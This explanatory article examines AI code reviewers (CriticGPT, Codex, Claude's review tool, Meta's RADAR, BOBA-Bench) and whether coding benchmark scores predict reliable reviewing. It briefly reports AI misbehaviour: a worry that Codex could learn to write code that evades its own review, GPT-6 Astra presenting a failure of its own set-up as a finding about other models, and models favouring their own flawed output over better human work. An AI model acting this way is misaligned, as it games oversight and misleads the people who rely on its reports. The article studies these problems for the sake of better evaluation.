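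Which reviewer is better can depend on how strictly each one grades its findings. Dong also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than the Haiku that wrote the programs. When only blocking defects counted, eight readings by Sonnet caught 4 of the 110 defective programs, and eight by GPT-5.6 Terra caught 33. When any finding counted, Sonnet flagged 59.1% of the defective programs and 34.0% of the correct ones, while Terra flagged 34.5% of the defective programs and 19.3% of the correct ones. Sonnet ran at temperature 0 and Terra did not, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

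Isolating the value of a different model requires comparing a mixed pair with two reviews by the better of the two reviewers, at equal false-alarm rates. Song's comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews comes closest, but the mixed pair found only six more of the 145 errors, too few to show a benefit.

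## OpenAI's code reviewer in daily use

A company that runs a reviewer on its own pull requests has to judge the tool by how developers respond to its comments and by which bugs still reach users, because it has no complete list of the bugs in the code. OpenAI has published figures of this kind for the reviewer in Codex, whose design draws on an earlier research model called CriticGPT.

### CriticGPT and planted bugs

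In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT received a question and an answer, and attached comments to quoted parts of the answer. One question asked for a Python function that opens files only inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`. CriticGPT commented that a directory with a similar name, such as `/safedir2`, would also pass the check.

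The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code in ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had found it in review. The researchers also asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. The researchers suspect this was because contractors agreed less often about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to.

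CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Ordinary ChatGPT also caught more than they did. When the mistakes were ChatGPT's own rather than planted, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Some tasks required libraries that the contractors didn't know, and the researchers expected that other people could have done better than the models.

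CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and changing how much they rewarded length, but they did not know which balance was best. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones.

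### From short snippets to whole repositories

CriticGPT read short, isolated pieces of code, and OpenAI did not consider it suitable for everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which OpenAI trained as part of its Codex models. The Codex reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms with these abilities than with the diff alone. Further training for review made its comments even less likely to be wrong or unimportant.

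People graded the comments. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz says even very experienced engineers struggled to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. She sometimes had trouble even with her own code, and needed an hour to discover that a comment she had thought wrong was right.

### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues weigh the benefit of a comment against the time and trouble it may cause. Let *p* be the chance that the comment is correct, *S* the cost saved if it is, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the harm done by a false alarm. Then

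expected value = *p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*.

The comment is worth making if this value is above zero, which means that

*p* > (*V* + *F*) ÷ (*S* + *F*).

OpenAI gives no values for these quantities, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose checking a comment takes a developer 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20, perhaps because the developer makes an unnecessary change. If catching a bug saves 120 minutes, a comment with a 50% chance of being right saves an average of 60 − 10 − 10 = 40 minutes. At a 20% chance, the average is 24 − 10 − 16 = −2 minutes, so the reviewer should leave the comment out. The table shows how the break-even point depends on the problem.

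| Problem | Minutes saved if the comment is right | Chance of being right needed |
|---|---|---|
| Typo in a private notebook | 5 | Never worth reporting |
| Minor bug | 20 | 75% |
| Ordinary bug | 120 | 21% |
| Bug that would cause an outage | 3,000 | 1% |

The typo isn't worth reporting even at 100% confidence, because checking the comment takes more time than fixing the typo would save. If checking takes an hour, as it did for Trębacz, the confidence threshold for reporting the ordinary bug rises from 21% to 57%.

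By these figures, a reviewer should report a possible outage even if the report is probably wrong. OpenAI nevertheless accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time, and a correct comment saves nothing if nobody reads it. The formula treats each comment separately, so it leaves this effect out unless *F* includes the loss from later comments that an annoyed developer ignores.

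Trębacz and colleagues call their chosen balance an opinionated guess. Teams can change it with written instructions, asking for anything from only the most critical and certain problems to as many findings as possible. OpenAI's product documentation, *Codex code review in GitHub*, still describes the reviews as focused on serious issues.

### Why a checker used in training needs the opposite balance

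OpenAI also uses automated checks while it trains models to write code. A check that misses a fault may reward the model for faulty code, so Trębacz and colleagues want these checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms.

The same formula helps explain this choice. No developer has to read a training check's objections, so *V* is close to zero, and one mistaken objection among many does little harm. With *V* at 0, *F* at 2 and *S* still at 120, an objection is worth making if it has at least a 1.6% chance of being right. The checker can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real pull requests often has to guess what the author intended.

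Repeated false objections can still do harm, because a model that learns to satisfy an oversensitive checker may start to write overly cautious or stylised code, which frustrates users. Trębacz and colleagues therefore train the reviewer for developers as a separate task.

### What authors did with the comments

By October 2025, the Codex reviewer was handling every pull request inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside. The table shows the figures that Trębacz and colleagues published.

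| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Comments inside OpenAI that the author addressed with a code change | 52.7% |
| Pull requests written entirely by Codex that received comments | 36% |
| Comments on those pull requests that led to a change | 46% |
| Comments on human-written pull requests that led to a change | 53% |
| Reactions to comments that were positive | Over 80% |

The share of comments that authors act on can be higher or lower than precision, the share that are correct. Authors may postpone a valid fix, or accept a bad suggestion because that is quicker than arguing with it, especially when Codex makes the change for them. Suppose 60 of a reviewer's 100 comments are correct, and authors act on 45 of those and 8 of the mistaken ones. The acted-on rate is 53%. It would also be 53% if only 40 of the 100 comments were correct and authors acted on all 40 and on 13 mistaken ones.

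The rate doesn't measure recall either, because it leaves out every bug that the reviewer did not mention. A reviewer that commented rarely, and only on the most obvious mistakes, could have a rate near 100%. The usefulness rate in *CR-Bench-v2* has the same limitation. OpenAI's reviewer made no comment on 64% of Codex-written pull requests, and the published figures don't show how many of those were sound.

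Positive reactions are even harder to interpret, since they come only from developers who chose to react.

The gap between 46% and 53% has several possible causes. The reviewer may be less accurate on code that Codex wrote, or the problems it finds there may be less important. Developers may also put less effort into a change that an agent produced in a few minutes, or may not understand it well enough to judge the reviewer's comments. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of pull request differ.

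### Known bugs in Codex's own code

A separate experiment comes closer to measuring recall. Trębacz and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.1-Codex, using different amounts of reasoning, could find problems that an earlier version of the reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the tokens needed to write the code, it found a large share of the serious problems. More reasoning mostly reduced false alarms.

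The reviewer found fewer of the known bugs in Codex-written code than in human-written code, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as the reasoning budget shrank. Codex's bugs may be harder to find. The same underlying model also wrote and reviewed the code, so the reviewer may repeat some of the errors that caused the bugs. Running a different company's model on the same two sets of bugs would help separate these explanations.

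The recall figures are probably too high for both kinds of code. The test set contains only bugs that an earlier Codex reviewer caught, so it excludes bugs that every version misses.

Trębacz and colleagues judge the reviewer by how often it raises problems that authors act on, and they consider it similarly effective on both kinds of code. The lower recall makes that conclusion doubtful. They also worry that Codex could learn to write code that escapes its own review, which they cannot measure directly.

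They report that fewer merged pull requests now need follow-up bug fixes, which would be better evidence than reactions or edits, but they give no figure. They also warn that teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee. Trębacz says in her talk that some people at OpenAI have started to do this.

### Giving the reviewer a team's own rules

More recently, OpenAI tested how a team's own review rules affect what Codex finds. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes a feature that lets teams write these rules in a file called AGENTS.md. On test changes with known rule violations, Codex found 98% of the problems it was required to find with the rules and 58.3% without them.

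One of Srikanth's examples is a change that renames a notification from `rawResponseItem/completed` to `rawResponseItem/done`. Another OpenAI product listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. The change looks harmless because the code compiles and the notification is marked as experimental. A reviewer can't be expected to know about the other product from the diff, so a one-line rule supplies that fact.

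The 98% therefore measures how well Codex applies a rule somebody has already written, not how many ordinary bugs it finds. The test also included sound changes, which Codex should not flag, but Srikanth gives no false alarm rate and notes that broad rules could easily create noise. By July 2026, OpenAI's weekly pull requests had more than doubled since the last quarter of 2025. Srikanth still calls Codex an additional reviewer and leaves enforcement to tests and required approvals.

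### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) introduced a similar product in March. Several agents search a pull request for bugs, check one another's findings and rank them by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool.

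Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Precision could still have been below 99%, because an engineer who ignores a false alarm may not mark it.

The tool averaged 7.5 findings on changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on changes of fewer than 50. That is less than 0.75 findings per 100 lines for the large changes and more than 1 for the small ones. Large changes may contain more routine code, but the tool may also miss more in them, as the agents did in CRBugBench.

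Anthropic also tested Claude on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that having it review every change would have stopped about a third of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This figure measures recall, unlike the share of findings that engineers mark as incorrect. The bugs had already escaped the company's other checks, so they were probably harder to find than most. The result does not include how many false alarms developers would have had to read.

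Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that passed several human and automated reviews as well as the tests. Claude Code was supposed to clear its old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after an hour, but it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. When Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty pull requests and the other repositories needed to understand them, the model found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. In this single case, the reviewer evidently needed both the right context and a strong enough model.

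By October, Anthropic had begun to reduce human review. Wang (2026) writes in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team now aims to minimize human review time without increasing incidents or reverts (changes that developers later undo). According to team results relayed by the blogger paddo (2026) in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the team merged over twice as many pull requests in September as in June, while the share it later reverted fell by over 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would still have risen by 20%. The share could also have fallen because changes became smaller or simpler.

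All the reviewers in that process are Claude models. In paddo's own work, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. Another review by Claude might have found some of those bugs too.

Anthropic's product did not approve pull requests when it launched in March. In November the company introduced Claude Ship, which can also fix and approve pull requests under a team's policies, as TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026) reports.

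### An industrial study of 4,335 pull requests

OpenAI and Anthropic are both describing their own products. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) studied a reviewer that Beko, a home appliance maker, had adapted from an open-source tool that used GPT-4. Some of the researchers worked for Beko, but they did not sell the tool. The study compared 1,568 pull requests that received automated reviews with 2,767 earlier ones that did not.

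Developers had to label each comment before they could merge their code. Of the 1,408 comments in the analysis, they marked 73.8% as "resolved" and 21.3% as "won't fix". The resolved share was 55% in one project and 90% in another. These figures may overstate how often developers changed their code, because marking a comment "resolved" was also a quick way to dismiss it. The researchers counted only 157 commits (saved sets of changes) after reviews, although one commit can address several comments.

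*State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026), by the review vendor Kodus, analyzed 180,739 suggestions and found that only 33% were implemented. Across Kodus, OpenAI and Beko, the share of feedback that developers acted on ranges from 33% to 74%. The companies counted different things, so the figures can't be used to rank the tools.

The effects on Beko's human reviewers and on closing times also varied between projects.

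| Project | Time to close, before | Time to close, after | Human comments per pull request, before | Human comments per pull request, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Pull requests took longer to close overall, possibly because developers spent time handling the bot's comments, which averaged 3.65 per pull request. But the study had no control group, and the researchers note that summer holidays may have slowed the work.

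In the second project, pull requests closed in half the time and human comments fell by more than three quarters. The tool may have dealt with problems that people used to raise, or people may have stopped looking, as one developer in the survey feared they would. We can't tell which explanation is right because the study didn't count the bugs that escaped review.

Fourteen of the 22 developers surveyed thought the tool had improved code quality slightly. Some complained about mistaken or irrelevant comments, and one complained that every fix led to a new, mostly redundant review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a more extreme case at Anthropic, where a pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review in one night.

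### What happens when people start from a model's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how automated reviews affect human reviewers. They planted 48 problems in small Java and Python programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews. In a third of the reviews, the developer had no automated review, and in another third, the developer received one by ChatGPT. In the rest, the developer received a list of all the planted problems, which the researchers presented as a model's work.

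| Starting point | Problems reported, on average | Planted problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 50% (median) |
| ChatGPT's review | 11.8 | 50% (median) |
| List of all planted problems | 9.6 | Usually 100% |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers who received them added few others. They kept most of ChatGPT's comments and focused on the lines those comments mentioned. The extra problems in their reviews were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of the planted problems at 2.2 out of 3 on average, compared with 1.6 for ChatGPT's additional findings.

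Neither kind of assistance saved time. Even when the list was complete and correct, developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. The effort of checking is *V* in OpenAI's formula, and better models don't remove it unless developers stop checking.

The study is too small to rule out an effect of ChatGPT's reviews on finding the planted problems. Based on the published estimate and its standard error, ChatGPT's help could have changed the odds of finding one by anything from halving them to doubling them. If people find a problem half the time without help, their chance of finding it with ChatGPT could be anywhere from about 33% to 66%. Most of the planted problems concerned structure or documentation, and only 22% of the Java problems and 36% of the Python problems were functional defects.

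McAleese and colleagues found that people wrote more complete reviews with CriticGPT's help. CriticGPT was trained to find bugs, whereas Tufano and colleagues used ordinary ChatGPT with a one-sentence prompt, so a better AI reviewer may well help more. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the model's review after they have submitted their own, so that they don't search only where the model flagged problems.

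### Meta's RADAR and the choice of easy changes

Meta removes the human reviewer for some changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate.

RADAR uses a language model, but only as one stage in a longer process. For most changes written by automated tools, the process works as follows:

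1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code subject to financial controls and sources without a good record. For one family of AI-generated changes, the instructions that produced them must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days.
2. A separate machine-learning model estimates the risk of an incident. Depending on the source, only the safest 50% or 20% of changes continue.
3. A language model reads the code. It approves the change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and everything in the change belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests.
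4. Approved changes wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them.

For changes written by people, the default is to consider only the safest 5%. Some fully predictable automated edits skip the language model completely.

Such a selection would be expected to have a low incident rate even if the language model contributed nothing. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 10 of 10,000 changes cause incidents. The 1,000 flagged changes would include 6 of them, and the other 9,000 would include 4. Before anybody reviewed the changes, the flagged ones would have an incident rate about 13 times that of the unflagged ones. RADAR's thresholds are much stricter than in this example, and it compares its selected changes with a group that includes the riskiest ones.

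Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the assignment was not random. They also relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50% and reported that safety did not suffer. But their revert and incident rates cover the whole period, so they could hide a rise after the threshold was relaxed. The claimed efficiency gain is also unclear, because they report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", and a time can't fall by more than 100%. They probably mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

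A footnote contains more relevant evidence. Experts who examined the incidents apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. Human review might still have caught less serious bugs, which Meta could test by sending a random sample of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers and counting the defects they find.

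## Does a strong coding benchmark score predict reliable reviewing?

Few teams know how many defects a reviewer would miss in their code. They can more easily look up how well a model writes code, because developers publish coding benchmark scores with almost every new model. Those scores would be a convenient guide if models that write better code also reviewed it more reliably.

### The case for trusting the score

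In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents can now replace mandatory human review for most changes. Much of his case rests on SWE-bench, where an agent has to read a real issue, find the right files and write a patch that passes the project's tests. GPT-4 initially solved about 1.7% of the tasks, and the best agents now solve more than 80%. An agent can also read the full file, the test suite and the version history, while a human reviewer often reads only the diff. Monperrus concludes that agents find defects at least as well as people do, and at lower cost.

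He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. He doesn't think agents need to be perfect, because he thinks human review is weak. He argues that people mostly comment on style and small improvements, and that they tend to approve agent-written code because it looks right and passes its tests.

Some of the evidence on reviewing supports him. On CRBugBench, the best model's recall@5 rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months. On BOBA-Bench, three successive Claude Opus models (4.8, 5 and 5.5) completed 39.2%, 61.6% and 66.7% of the chains of coding requests. Their Youden's J as reviewers also rose, from 0.03 to 0.08 to 0.15.

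The inference from a coding score to reliable review needs three premises:

1. A high benchmark score reflects a general ability to work with code.
2. A model that can write correct code can recognise incorrect code.
3. A model that can recognise incorrect code will reject it in practice, and will accept correct code.

Monperrus supports the inference with research on reviewing itself, but the two studies he relies on most date from 2022 and 2023, before today's coding agents existed. The inference therefore depends mostly on its premises.

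### Does one score reflect general coding ability?

In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested the first premise on Django, the project that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used subset of SWE-bench. They built three kinds of task from Django's code: writing a method from its description, finishing a half-written method, and repairing a corrupted method with the help of an error trace.

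They then tested models that other groups had trained to raise SWE-bench scores, using records of agents resolving issues. If this training had taught the models to work with code in general, it should also have helped with other tasks in the same project. The training gave limited gains or none on the Django tasks and the contest problems in LiveCodeBench.

The models were open-weight, had 7 to 32 billion parameters, which is much smaller than the leading models, and worked without tools. Shibaev and colleagues also accept that a large and consistent gap on a benchmark is often a reasonable sign of a gap in ability. Their result mainly undermines conclusions drawn from small gaps, especially when a developer has trained a model for that benchmark.

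Combining many benchmarks into one index reduces this problem but hides differences between skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

### Is checking easier than writing?

The second premise is more plausible for rejecting a program than for accepting one. A reviewer starts with a finished program and needs only one fault to reject it, so tracing a single call is enough to reject the buggy `gcd` function. Accepting a program requires confidence that no permitted input makes it fail, and a reviewer that has found nothing may have looked in the wrong places. Finding the one order total at which a discount rule fails can take as much understanding as writing the rule.

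The matched pairs in BOBA-Bench are a fairly direct test of whether a model that can solve a coding request can also catch wrong solutions to it, because the model that wrote each wrong submission had solved the same request in another attempt. Every model still accepted more than two thirds of its own wrong submissions.

A model solved each of these requests on some attempts and failed on others, so they were probably near the limit of its ability. It might be better at checking work well within its ability. But a team most needs a reviewer for work that the author sometimes gets wrong, and on these requests a model that could write a correct solution did not always recognise a wrong one.

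A reviewer could write its own solution and compare the outputs with those of the code under review, but a difference would show only that at least one of the two programs was wrong.

### Ten models ranked twice

We can test whether coding performance predicts reliable reviewing by ranking the ten models in BOBA-Bench twice, once by the share of chains they completed and once by their J as reviewers. Models with the same published J share a rank.

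| Model | Chains completed | Coding rank | Youden's J | Review rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 1 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 2 | 0.08 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 3 | 0.01 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 4 | 0.05 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 5 | 0.01 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 6 | −0.02 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 | 50.3% | 7 | 0.01 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 45.2% | 8 | 0.04 | 4.5 |
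| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 9 | 0.04 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 10 | 0.03 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if they are reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, it equals

1 − 6 × Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. Here the squared differences add up to 100.5, which gives 0.39, or 0.38 after a correction for ties. The two Opus models at the top account for the positive result. Among the other eight models, the correlation is −0.23.

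Ten models are too few to show much about whether benchmark scores predict reliable reviewing. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.8, so the data are consistent with both a strong relationship and none. With ten models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If the true correlation were 0.38, a study would need about 50 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. The ten models are also not really independent, because seven come from two companies.

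The result also depends on which coding score is used. Cuadron and Gupta measured how often each model completed a single request when starting from the developers' code, which resembles an ordinary benchmark, and when starting from its own earlier code that had passed every test. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with J.

| Coding score | All ten models | Without Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 |
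|---|---|---|
| Chains completed | 0.38 | −0.23 |
| Single requests, starting from the developers' code | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Single requests, starting from the model's own verified code | −0.07 | −0.25 |

The 0.73 correlation is the best evidence here that coding scores predict reviewing, but it is fragile. The ten scores behind it all lie between 93.2% and 96.5%, a narrower range than the confidence interval for Fable 5 alone (92.3% to 97.4%), so another run could easily reorder the models. The models also attempted partly different sets of requests, and trying several scores makes it more likely that one will correlate well by chance.

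J has the same weakness. Most of the reviewers performed so close to chance that their ranking is largely noise, which would hide a relationship if there were one. The data do support the narrower claim that the best coder in this group was also the best reviewer, although it still reviewed poorly.

### Similar coders, opposite reviewers

A coding score doesn't show how strict a model is as a reviewer. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 completed nearly the same share of chains, 53.2% and 51.5%. But when reviewing, Astra accepted 40% of the wrong code and Fable 5 accepted 93%. Astra also rejected 58% of the correct code, compared with 1% for Fable 5.

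In 1,000 submissions with 86 mistakes, Fable 5 would catch five or six mistakes and block 11 correct submissions. Astra would catch 51 mistakes and block 534 correct submissions. A team that looked only at the coding scores would have no reason to expect such different results.

A model's developer predicted its strictness better than its coding score did. All three GPT models were strict, although their coding ranks ranged from third to eighth, and the other seven models were lenient. GPT-5.6's strictness apparently extends beyond code. When three models checked whether BOBA-Bench's specifications were detailed enough, GPT-5.6 initially objected to 21.5% of them, Fable 5 to 12.0% and GLM-5.2 to 10.6%.

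Strictness also depends on the prompt. GPT-4o became much stricter when Jin and Chen asked it for an explanation and a fix, but its score on any coding benchmark would have been the same. The third premise therefore fails unless somebody measures strictness with the prompt the reviewer will use.

### What coding benchmarks leave out

A typical coding benchmark scores the programs a model submits, but doesn't measure whether the model can detect its own errors. Suppose two models each solve 90 of 100 tasks. One can identify its 10 failures, while the other rates all 100 of its solutions as equally likely to be correct. They get the same score, but the first would probably be a much better reviewer.

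Monperrus recognises that a model may silently approve code it doesn't understand. He suggests requiring several independent agents to agree, and training reviewers to abstain when they are unsure. Both suggestions are sensible, but agreement helps less when the agents miss the same problems. The reviewers in BOBA-Bench already had the option to abstain, and the published rates imply that most of them almost never used it.

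Reviewers also see a different mix of errors from the one in benchmarks, because tests and the author's own checks remove the obvious ones first. Suppose an author makes 80 obvious mistakes and 20 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 95% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. If the reviewer sees all 100, it catches 80 on average. If testing first removes 76 of the obvious mistakes and 2 of the subtle ones, the reviewer catches an average of 7.4 of the remaining 22, or 34%, even though its ability hasn't changed.

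Reviewing can get harder as models get better at writing code. An agent that tests its work more thoroughly gets a higher benchmark score, but the mistakes it leaves are harder for a reviewer to catch. If one company's model both writes and reviews the code, an improvement in writing could cancel out much of an improvement in reviewing.

Public benchmarks also leave out knowledge that only insiders have, which helps explain why agents scored lower on the private repositories in CRBugBench. The stronger models still did better there, so the public results were useful for comparing models but overstated how many bugs a team should expect them to catch.

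### Why review scores do not transfer either

A score from a review benchmark may not help a team avoid these problems, because published error rates for reviewers range from almost perfect to almost useless.

| Code under review | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short programs, mostly with planted bugs | about 1% | 4–6% |
| Short reference solutions with accidental bugs | about 40% | n/a |
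| Django patches that had passed the ordinary tests | 45–78% | 6–20% |
| Finished submissions in BOBA-Bench | 40–95% | 1–58% |

The first two rows come from Farrag, the third from Shen and colleagues and the last from Cuadron and Gupta. Differences between the models used in each study can't be the main explanation for the variation, because the same model's results vary almost as widely. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% of the buggy hardware modules in Mahmud's study and 51% of the wrong Django patches at high effort. Opus 5.5 missed 47% of those patches at medium effort and 77% of the wrong submissions in BOBA-Bench.

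The type of defect explains a large part of the range. Farrag's six reviewers missed about 1% of the planted bugs and 40% of the accidental ones, using the same prompt for both. A planted bug usually makes code fail on ordinary inputs. The accidental bugs had survived for years in published reference solutions, and many affect only unusual inputs.

Sampling widens the gap because an author who ran the tests would not have submitted most of the buggy short programs, whereas nearly all the wrong code in the last two rows had already been through tests. Those two experiments therefore measured how reviewers handle bugs that remain after testing, as in the example with 22 remaining mistakes.

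Finally, the specifications differ. A few sentences can state what a short function must do, but a reviewer in BOBA-Bench also has to work out from the code what earlier requests established, and most of what it reads is irrelevant.

Unfair specifications probably explain little of the range. Even if a third of the submissions marked wrong were acceptable, and Opus 5.5 accepted those as often as it accepted other correct code, its miss rate on the rest would be 69% instead of 77%.

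No study has varied the type of defect, the sampling and the specification one at a time with the same reviewers, so we can't say how much each affects the rates. But the rates are compatible, because a reviewer can catch nearly every obvious bug in a small function and still miss most of the mistakes that remain in finished work. The lower rows of the table are more relevant to a team that uses a reviewer after an agent has run its own tests.

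### Level on an index, 17 points apart at work

Benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to other kinds of professional work. Epoch AI tested this by giving models tasks from its own staff's jobs and grading the results by hand. In October, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores each output by the share of an employee's requirements that it meets. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. This counts as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment.

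In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. This resembles a failed review, because catching the mistake would have required Astra to check whether its own set-up was at fault.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, but Fable scored 17 points higher when people graded the work. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

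The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a more serious fault than the leniency seen in BOBA-Bench, where GPT models accepted more of their own code whether it was right or wrong. It could lead a model to replace a sound human solution with a worse one of its own.

The test covered a few tasks at one organisation, whose staff also set the standard, and none of the tasks was code review. It shows that two models tied on an index can differ greatly in practical work, but not which of the two would be the better reviewer.

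### How to test a reviewer on a team's own code

Since neither kind of benchmark score transfers well, a team that plans to rely on a model reviewer should test it on the team's own code. Yang and colleagues recommend that teams build a private version of CRBugBench, and teams can adapt the method to test a reviewer's verdicts.

The team first collects defects that people confirmed and fixed, both those that reviewers caught and those that reached users. It traces each one to the change that introduced it. Automatic tracing is unreliable, so a developer should confirm every link. The developer should also check that a reviewer could have detected the defect from the information available at the time.

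The sound changes are harder to choose. One source is changes that have been in use for several months without being fixed or reverted. These should resemble the defective changes in size and purpose, because otherwise a reviewer could score well by rejecting anything large. Another source is the defective changes with their later fixes applied, which gives matched pairs like those in BOBA-Bench.

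Some changes labeled sound will contain defects that nobody has found. Farrag's experience with the short programs suggests reading every rejection of a supposedly sound change before counting it as an error. Someone should also read the rejections of defective changes to check that the reviewer named the real defect.

The team should evaluate the reviewer under the conditions of everyday use, with the same prompt, documents and permissions. If the team runs tests before review, the sample should contain only changes that passed them. The team should remove all repository history later than the change under review and block access to the fixes. It should tune the prompt on a separate set of changes and decide beforehand what error rates it would accept.

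The number of changes needed depends on the error rate and on how precisely the team wants to know it. For a rate *p* and a margin of error *e*, a 95% confidence interval requires about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *e*²

independent cases. The defective and the sound changes each need their own calculation.

| Expected rate | Cases for a margin of ±10 points | ±5 points | ±3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
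| 50% | 97 | 385 | 1,068 |
| 20% | 62 | 246 | 683 |
| 10% | 35 | 139 | 385 |

Suppose a team tests a reviewer on 100 defective and 200 sound changes. The reviewer catches 60 of the defective changes and rejects 20 of the sound ones, so J, the catch rate minus the false rejection rate, is 0.50, with a margin of about 0.10. The true catch rate is probably between 50% and 69%, and the true false rejection rate between 7% and 15%, by the Wilson method.

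The second range, for false rejections, matters because most real changes are sound. If 5% of the team's changes are defective, the measured rates imply that 24% of rejections would be right, but uncertainty about false rejections alone means the figure could be anywhere from 17% to 32%. A team can easily narrow this range by testing the reviewer on more sound changes, which are usually plentiful.

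To compare two reviewers, a team should give both the same changes and count the defects that only one of them catches. If reviewer A catches 20 of 100 defects that B misses, and B catches 10 that A misses, A's 10-point lead could still be due to chance (*p* = 0.10). At this rate of disagreement, the team would need about 230 defects for an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference. If each reviewer were given different defects, and their true catch rates were 60% and 50%, the team would need about 385 defects per reviewer.

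Many teams don't have hundreds of well-documented defects, but a smaller test can still identify a bad reviewer. If a model catches only 6 of 30 defects, its true catch rate is probably between 10% and 37%. That range is too wide to rank good reviewers, but it is enough to rule out the model if it was supposed to catch at least half.
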